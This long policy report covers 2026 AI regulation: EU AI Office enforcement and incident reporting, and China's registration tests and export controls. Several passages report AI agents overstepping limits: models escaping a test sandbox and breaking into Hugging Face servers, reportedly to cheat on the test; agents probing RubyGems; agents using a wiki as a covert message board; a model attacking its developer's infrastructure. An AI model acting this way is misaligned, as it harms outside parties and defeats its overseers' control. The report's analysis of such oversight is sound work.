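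That changed in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' 14 October report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One of the questions was whether the developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

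In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

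On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is not known to have fined any provider under the Act or ordered one to withdraw a model.

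### Hugging Face and the duty to report

In July OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). Two of its models had escaped from a supposedly secure environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test.

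*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. Yet Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

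Benifei's complaint needs qualifying, because OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, though it isn't clear whether the report arrived before the blog post. Even if it did, members of Parliament could have learned the news from the company, since the Act doesn't require the Office to publish such reports. The Office also had no power in July to compel answers or demand access to the models. For that incident, Benifei's criticism applies more fairly to the Act's timetable than to the Office.

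The reporting duty has a more lasting weakness in its definition of a "serious incident". According to DLA Piper (2025), the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no deaths, and a model-sharing platform isn't obviously critical infrastructure. OpenAI would have to report it only if the damage counted as serious harm to property, or under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

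Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents soon gave grounds for that worry. In May, the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed this on 11 September, and a week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

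In the other case, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that it had received a report, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report the incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming the story publicly.

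Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly and reporting only the gravest cases. That reading is defensible, since a week of strange traffic on a wiki is hard to fit into the Act's definition, but it defeats much of the purpose of reporting. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim and would have been hard to conceal. A supervisor most needs reports of smaller incidents that outsiders wouldn't notice, because several of them together may show that a developer can't contain its models.

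Companies have less reason to withhold reports than they may fear, because filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Commission's reporting template, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The Commission could also state in guidance that any unauthorised access by a model to an outside computer system is reportable. Companies could apply this simple rule within hours, without first estimating the harm.

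### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The Act's exemption for research and testing before release could decide any formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. The agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told Euronews in October that the exemption may prevent the Office from acting on such incidents.

The Commission seems to have a different theory. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 lends that theory some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also covers only models that are not yet on the market. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.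 If Europeans could already use it in July, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for that model.

The companies have a stronger case for a prototype that they had never released. The Commission would have to argue that a provider's duties for the models it sells also cover how it handles unreleased ones. It might point out that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI never planned for its models to attack Hugging Face.

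The Commission may also have difficulty fining companies over the break-in and the RubyGems episode, because both happened before it could impose fines. The duties were already in force, so the Commission can argue that it is only enforcing existing law, but no court has ruled on this. A fine would be easier to defend if it were for conduct since August, such as a continuing failure to report an incident or a misleading answer to one of the October questions.

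### Staff, access and the member states

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan. That is a small number, especially if the unit does much of its own testing. An evaluation that took 5,000 hours, in line with the thousands that outside testers spent on Anthropic's Fable 5, would occupy about three people for a year, assuming each works about 1,600 hours. The unit could manage a few such evaluations at a time, but not one for every new model from every large developer. Its staff presumably also have to read the providers' reports and answers. Outside experts can help, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing.

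The staff shortage matters because the rules rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. A company that understated its training computation, for instance, could avoid the systemic-risk duties, and the Office would struggle to detect this from documents alone.

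By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two of the strongest American models, Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. But ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and it isn't clear whether the Office's own evaluators have used either model or receive ENISA's findings. The spokesperson said in December that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, which implies that it had not yet used Article 92 to demand access from either company.

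Such a demand could also conflict with US law. If the Office had already had its powers in June and had asked for access to Mythos 5 while the US licence requirement applied, Anthropic would have had to risk penalties in either the EU or the United States.

Many national authorities have been slow to start. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The delay affects people who use a frontier model inside another company's product, such as an insurer's chatbot, because the authority that should enforce the transparency rules may not be ready. It doesn't weaken the AI Office's power over model developers, whom the Office supervises directly. Member states have more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses,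 which the EU has postponed to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

### How the Commission answers its critics

The Commission denies that the Act is toothless. On 11 September Regnier told journalists that it was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He added that it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

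The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. This order makes sense because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and may explain more in a meeting than in a letter that their lawyers have drafted. The Office also has too few evaluators to fight every company at once. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the Office was expected to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers.

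Outsiders can't judge whether the talks achieve anything, which is the weakness of the approach. The Office was already holding them in May, when OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, but it received no incident report. The signatories of the open letter therefore want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Evaluating OpenAI's and Anthropic's models looks like the sensible next step. The Office has received documents from both companies and found the first set insufficient, and it would learn more about the risk of another escape by testing the models and their safeguards than by asking a third round of questions.

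## China: how an AI service is assessed and registered before public release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it, send the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and wait for a registration number. A service that needs a number can't lawfully open without one, even though Chinese law calls the process a filing, which sounds like a mere notification. In the EU, a provider can launch a model while officials are still reading its report. The Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says, above all about politics. They barely measure whether it could break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen.

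### The layers of rules

China's rules for AI services are based on three national laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The legislature amended the oldest, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical norms and stronger "safety risk monitoring and assessment", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Article 20 is addressed to the state, so it sets no new test for developers, though regulators could cite it if they wrote one.

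The amendment also raised the fines for neglecting cybersecurity duties. An ordinary network operator now faces up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), twenty times the old maximum, if the consequences are grave, such as a large-scale data leak. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure is 10 million yuan. Both are small sums for a company the size of Alibaba, and far less than the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. Suspension would hurt a big developer much more, and regulators can order it under the generative AI rules when a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

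The CAC and other ministries jointly write rules that rank below the statutes. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, set up a registry where influential online services file details of how their algorithms work. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters faces, voices and other media, and require providers to label the results.

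The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) draw on both sets of rules. Seven government bodies, including the CAC, issued them, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, publishes a translation. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads false information. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

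Stricter labelling rules took effect in September 2025, requiring both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has penalised apps including Jimeng AI and the video editor Jianying for labelling violations.

The technical standards set the numerical requirements. The most important standard for registration, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it in full. The T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But the drafters wrote it to support registration, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a registration number. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Baidu helped to draft it, alongside universities and a research institute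 of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

### Why there is no single AI law

China still had no national law dedicated to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive law. The justice minister, He Rong, had said in March that research into AI legislation would accelerate that year. The government is not known to have published a draft.

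The most likely reason for the delay is that regulators have managed without a comprehensive statute. They turned the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures into final rules in three months, far faster than a legislature could have passed such a law. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the new clause as part of a shift towards sector-specific rules. Hogue-Spears observes in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing prefers to extend its existing instruments.

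A comprehensive law would also force the leadership to settle questions such as who pays when an AI agent causes damage. The leadership may prefer to leave these questions open while it wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that China was giving development more weight than risk. They believe its policy experts hope technical standards and model evaluations can limit the dangers without burdensome new regulation.

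### Deciding whether a service must register

A provider must first determine whether it serves the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content, whether people use them through an app or a programming interface.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment from every provider (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower wording comes from older rules for online platforms, where it covers forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services that let people express opinions or organise.

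A general chatbot that answers questions about news and history clearly fits this description. The provider of a program that only removes background noise from recordings has a good argument that the program doesn't. Many services fall between the two, and the measures have no exemption for services with few users. The regulators decide which services fit the description, so a company in doubt has good reason to register.

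A business that builds its product on another company's registered model through an API normally goes through a lighter local procedure. The full procedure is mainly for companies that train or substantially adapt a model.

### Screening the training data

The standard lists 31 kinds of risky content. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violate personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for specialised services such as medical advice. The other 29 make up the "illegal and unhealthy" information that providers must look for in training data.

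Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider can't collect from that source. It checks again after collection, applying the same limit, and must then filter everything it has kept.

The standard's appendix suggests how to check the filtered data. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software examines at least 10% of the data of each type, and at least 98% must be clean. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the automated check would cover at least 1.5 trillion tokens, while the human reviewers would see only a tiny fraction of the text. The pass mark may be lower for the human check because people notice problems that keyword lists miss.

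Providers must also draw training data from several sources for each language and combine foreign data with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't define. They need people's consent before training on their personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. Annotators, who write or label examples to train the model, must pass an assessment before they start work. A second person must approve every example meant to make the model safer.

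### Testing the answers

The provider next prepares a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions that might provoke risky answers and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer.

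The third bank discourages developers from making a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a Chinese chatbot has to answer acceptable questions about the political system and refuse those that officials would consider an attempt to provoke illegal content.

| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
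|---|---|---|
| Training data, by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Answers, by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
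| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard, but the refusal rates and sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods, so a provider could in theory propose different ones.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before further processing. A developer therefore can't meet the 90% requirement by putting a keyword filter in front of a badly trained model. A sample of 1,000 is also large enough that luck matters fairly little. A model that gives clean answers to 88% of such questions would score 90% or more only about 3% of the time.

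### A model that fails by refusing too much

Suppose a developer tests a new text chatbot. Human reviewers find risky content in 62 of 1,000 answers:

(1,000 − 62) / 1,000 = 93.8%

The automated check finds 45 risky answers in its own sample of 1,000, for a pass rate of 95.5%. Of the 300 questions it should refuse, the model refuses 291, or 97%. So far it has passed everything. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer:

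24 / 300 = 8%

The limit is 5%, or 15 questions. The standard requires a model to achieve every expected result, so this one fails for being too cautious. Perhaps it declines any question that mentions an ethnic minority, including harmless ones about festivals.

The developer trains the model to answer more freely and repeats the tests. The model now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, or 4%, but it now also refuses only 282 of the 300 it should refuse, or 94%. It needs to refuse 285 to pass, so it fails again, and the developer has to find training examples that teach it to distinguish the two kinds of question better.

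All 31 risks carry the same weight in the pass rate. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the first bank concern separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong, lose 2.5 percentage points and still pass. No Chinese official would be likely to accept such a model, so the decision must depend on more than the published score.

### Submitting the results and getting a number

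The provider applies through the CAC's office in its province. Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers submit a safety assessment report when they file. The application normally also includes the keyword list, test questions, annotation rules, user agreement and access to the model.

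Officials then put their own questions to the model. This is the most important check, because the provider wrote the questions for its own tests and could have made them easy. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider has to correct the model and try again. The provincial office passes acceptable applications to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and issues the number. The algorithm filing under the 2022 rules is in a separate registry, so a large chatbot may have two numbers.

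The first half of this process is fairly predictable because a company can run the published standard's tests before it applies. It can't test its service on the officials' questions beforehand, and which answers count as unacceptable may change with political events.

After registration, the provider must still monitor what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employ enough staff to watch over the quality of the answers. Even a model that runs on a phone needs safety logs and keyword screening of its answers. The provider must repeat its internal assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important", so developers have to judge whether extra training has changed a model enough to qualify.

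### What the tests miss about dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks don't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape human control. Some of them could partly cover such dangers. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, and a provider could include questions asking for them in its question bank. But the tests only record whether an answer contains prohibited content, not how capable the model is.

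A model like Anthropic's Mythos could therefore score very highly in the Chinese tests by answering political questions correctly and refusing crude requests for malware. The procedure would not reveal what the model could do if given a hacking task and several hours to work on it. The American benchmark does measure cyber capability, but not what a model says about politics or anything else.

The standard's cybersecurity provisions require providers to look for backdoors in the model, fix flaws in the software they used to build it, and guard against users who try to manipulate it or steal data. These measures protect the model and its users from attackers but do nothing to stop an attacker from using the model against somebody else.

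Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The standard fits that description, but not all of it is censorship. It also covers discrimination, leaks of personal data and dangerous medical advice, which Western developers test for too, though few of them publish pass marks.

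### Framework 2.0 and the larger risks

Chinese officials have written about the larger dangers in non-binding guidance. Two bodies under the CAC, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a revision of the 2024 version. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* dates the release to 15 September 2025, during China's annual cybersecurity week.

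The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, including to terrorists. Its main remedy is to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. This is sensible but incomplete, because a model can infer some information missing from its training data, and a system that searches the web can find more. Sheehan and Singer note that the framework itself mentions such retrieval as a danger.

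To prevent loss of control, the framework calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages and for developers to build in "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. China Daily reports that the framework includes a warning that future AI systems becoming self-aware or trying to break free of human control cannot be ruled out. The framework also has a scheme for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, which sector regulators are supposed to adapt to their own fields.

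The framework does not bind companies. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk in the United States, but expect China to turn its version into standards and regulation much faster. They had some evidence for this, because officials had already introduced labelling standards that grew out of the first framework. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 also invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

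### No binding frontier rule by December 2026

More than a year later, no binding Chinese rule is known to require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law mentions risk assessment but leaves the details to later rules. The April 2026 trial guideline on ethics review comes closest because it requires experts to review some high-risk work, but an ethics committee isn't equipped to measure a model's hacking ability.

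In July, Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are more ordinary than the risks described in Framework 2.0. Mills writes that the CAC published a Framework 3.0 in September 2026, covering AI agents and open-source models, but no other report of it is known. Both earlier versions were guidance.

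Support for mandatory tests may be growing among Chinese experts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Its review of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses. The recommendations don't represent any government's position.

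Hogue-Spears argues that China could close the gap easily. Regulators already require an assessment before release, so they would only need new standards that specify which capabilities trigger a closer review and what evidence the developer must file. They could also attach conditions to a registration, such as allowing only approved institutions to use the full model.

He is probably right about the law. The practical side would be harder, because a provincial office that knows how to judge answers about history would need people who can assess whether a model can break into a power grid. Giving an agent a realistic network to attack, and making sure it performs at its full ability, takes much more skill than asking a chatbot 300 questions.

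### Research, internal tools and services abroad

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model of any size without registering it, and a bank can use one to summarise its own documents. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

The exemption makes sense for content control, because a model that only engineers use can't sway public opinion, but it makes much less sense for the dangers in Framework 2.0. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A Chinese company running the same test would have had no duty under the Interim Measures to register the models first. The EU's exemption for research raises a similar problem.

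A Chinese company that offers a service only to users abroad is also outside the measures, although it may have to comply with export rules and the law of the country where it operates. The measures do cover a foreign company that serves people in mainland China. If its service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical steps against it, which in practice means blocking. The amended Cybersecurity Law holds anyone overseas responsible for activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, with possible sanctions if the consequences are grave. Before the amendment, this liability covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

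### Where open weights stand

The Interim Measures regulate services, so they don't clearly apply to a developer that only posts a model's weights for download. A business that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them in China is itself a provider, and must register if its service comes under Article 17. Most large Chinese developers also run their own chatbots, which they must register, but the measures don't require officials to examine a model's weights before the developer publishes them.

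This matters more in China than elsewhere. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) counts twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, all of which had published the weights of at least one. It counts only six such developers in the United States, two of which had open models. Yet China has no equivalent of the EU's duties for open models with systemic risk.

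Framework 2.0 warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything that others build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but are unsatisfied with its remedy, which is to better assess how flaws spread. Registration can't do much about these risks either, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals that the developer instilled for the tests.

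Some developers have begun to limit releases voluntarily. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Party-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published a policy in early December that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax went further, restricting some capabilities in the public version of its new model, M4, and planning to offer them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions. In the company's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure.

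The arrangement resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, and Ma presents it as the company's own decision. MiniMax found the danger through tests that the Chinese standard doesn't require. Anyone who obtains the weights of the public version can try to train the missing abilities back in, and the registration system cannot stop them.

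## China: how the Communist Party directs the regulators and limits foreign access

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) answers to both the Communist Party and the state. It shares supervision of AI with at least six ministries and agencies, whose aims often differ. In 2026 several of them began to treat the country's best AI as a strategic asset. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to give up its purchase of the startup Manus, and in October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

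### What "Party-led" means in institutions

The CAC's staff work under two names. As a government agency, the CAC writes rules, registers services and fines companies. As the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it prepares and carries out the decisions of a Party body that Xi Jinping has led since 2014. That body was called a leading group until the Party made it a commission in 2018. Directors of the CAC have also served as deputy heads of the Party's propaganda department, which helps explain why the registration tests focus so heavily on politics.

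A policy can therefore begin in a commission that meets in private and reach companies as an ordinary regulation, and the companies cannot read the discussion that led to it.

A second Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, sets priorities for research. The Party created it in March 2023 and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its office. That ministry is one of the two behind the October export controls.

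The Politburo, made up of the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, is above both commissions. It held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At the second, Xi called for faster work on AI laws and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Officials, whose careers the Party controls, learn from such statements which proposals the leadership will welcome, though the statements place no duty on companies.

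The Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the board must hear the Party committee's views before making major decisions. Committees in private companies have no comparable formal power, and outsiders know little about what they do. Shareholdings are easier to trace. In 2021 a company part-owned by a CAC-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

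### From a Party plan to a binding rule

The rules on recommendation algorithms show how a line in a Party document becomes law. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year plan for a "rule-of-law society". Among many other measures, the plan called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, without specifying their contents.

The CAC published draft rules on algorithms in August 2021 and issued the final version at the end of that year with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. The rules took effect about 15 months after the plan. The Central Committee had chosen the technologies, but the four agencies decided almost everything that mattered to a developer, including the algorithm registry.

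The origins of the 2026 export controls are less clear. Hogue-Spears notes that on 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must remain "always under human control". Three months later the commerce ministry justified its draft controls with almost the same phrase. But officials had been discussing restrictions on foreign access since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, so the speech can't have started the work. It may have helped those who wanted controls, but Chinese officials also routinely borrow a leader's words to support existing plans.

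### The other supervisors

| Body | Main interest in AI |
|---|---|
| CAC | Public services and what they say |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Growth of the industry, telecommunications, technical standards |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security |
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage and leaks of sensitive technology |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; security reviews of foreign investment |
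| Ministry of Commerce | Trade and export controls |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and research ethics |

The agencies' interests conflict over open-weight models. The industry ministry sees a free, capable model as a cheap way to spread AI through Chinese factories. The CAC has reason to dislike it, because users can remove its refusals on political topics. State security officials may worry about what foreign rivals could learn from it, while trade officials see an advantage in foreign developers coming to depend on Chinese technology. No statute ranks these aims, so the agencies have to negotiate or ask the leadership to decide.

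Chips cause a similar conflict. Chinese developers are short of computing power and want Nvidia's chips, but the planners want them to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the security agencies distrust American hardware.

The agencies often handle such conflicts by issuing joint rules, as they did with the 2023 measures on generative AI. The CAC dropped its plan to require an assessment from every provider, which suggests that companies and the growth-minded ministries had some success in arguing against it, though none of the agencies published its objections.

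### Control without published law

Chinese regulators can also summon a company for a talk, usually as a warning. A company that depends on the same regulator for its registration has good reason to take the warning seriously. In the best-documented AI case, the CAC announced on 31 July 2025 that it had summoned the American supplier Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

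Accounts of what happened afterwards come mostly from unnamed sources. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The CAC published no such order. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both reports are plausible and fit the government's known worries about dependence and leaks. But outsiders cannot tell how many people received the guidance, how firmly officials worded it, or whether it still applies.

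Campaigns are much more public. In April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included unregistered services and tools that produce fake nude images. By June the CAC reported having acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Campaigns enforce existing rules suddenly, so a service that has run unregistered for a year may be shut down within a week.

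Courts offer limited protection against any of this. A company can sue an agency over a particular decision, such as a fine, but it can't ask a court to strike down the regulation behind it. Courts also don't hear cases against Party bodies. If a company receives only an oral warning, it has no formal decision to challenge. The Foreign Investment Law makes the outcome of a security review of a foreign takeover final, so Meta couldn't challenge it in a Chinese court, whereas Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon in two courts and won in one.

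### The order to unwind the Manus purchase

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and it attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent into its products. Several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news, according to Rong (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*.

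In April 2026 the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Hogue-Spears describes the deal as already completed by then. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. This case is the firmest evidence of the new policy because both the order and the company's withdrawal are public.

Rong presents the deal as a way around Chinese controls, in which a company develops technology in China, sets up a shell company in Singapore and sells both to a large American company. Researchers at Fudan University's development institute called this going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that the company washes off its Chinese origins. Founders have more ordinary reasons to leave, such as foreign customers, foreign investors and access to American models and chips. Whatever their reasons, the order showed them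 that moving the headquarters doesn't end the Chinese government's claim over technology developed in China.

However, no agency is reported to have stopped Manus from leaving China in the summer of 2025, and officials intervened only when an American buyer appeared. New State Council rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, have closed some of this gap. Rong explains that the rules govern where a company's people and shares may go, while the export catalogue defines which technologies count as national assets.

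### The summer talks on foreign access

During the summer the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Hogue-Spears writes that the talks covered unreleased models. According to Gradient Flow, the talks were held in private and also involved the NDRC, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By late July the ministry had made no decision, and the only written proposal was an unofficial one from a round table of legal scholars.

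These accounts rest on reported meetings, and the Ministry of Commerce published no minutes. When the draft controls appeared in October, the ministry's spokesperson (2026) partly confirmed the accounts, saying that officials had consulted the main companies, research institutes and industry bodies beforehand. The spokesperson didn't name the companies or describe what they had asked for.

### The October draft

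The commerce and science ministries published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. According to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, companies can't export technologies the catalogue prohibits and need a licence for those it restricts. They can export anything not in the catalogue as long as they register the contract.

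The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence, as would some designs for AI and memory chips.

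Most commercial developers will care more about the thresholds for large models. As Rong sets them out, the core technology of a model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

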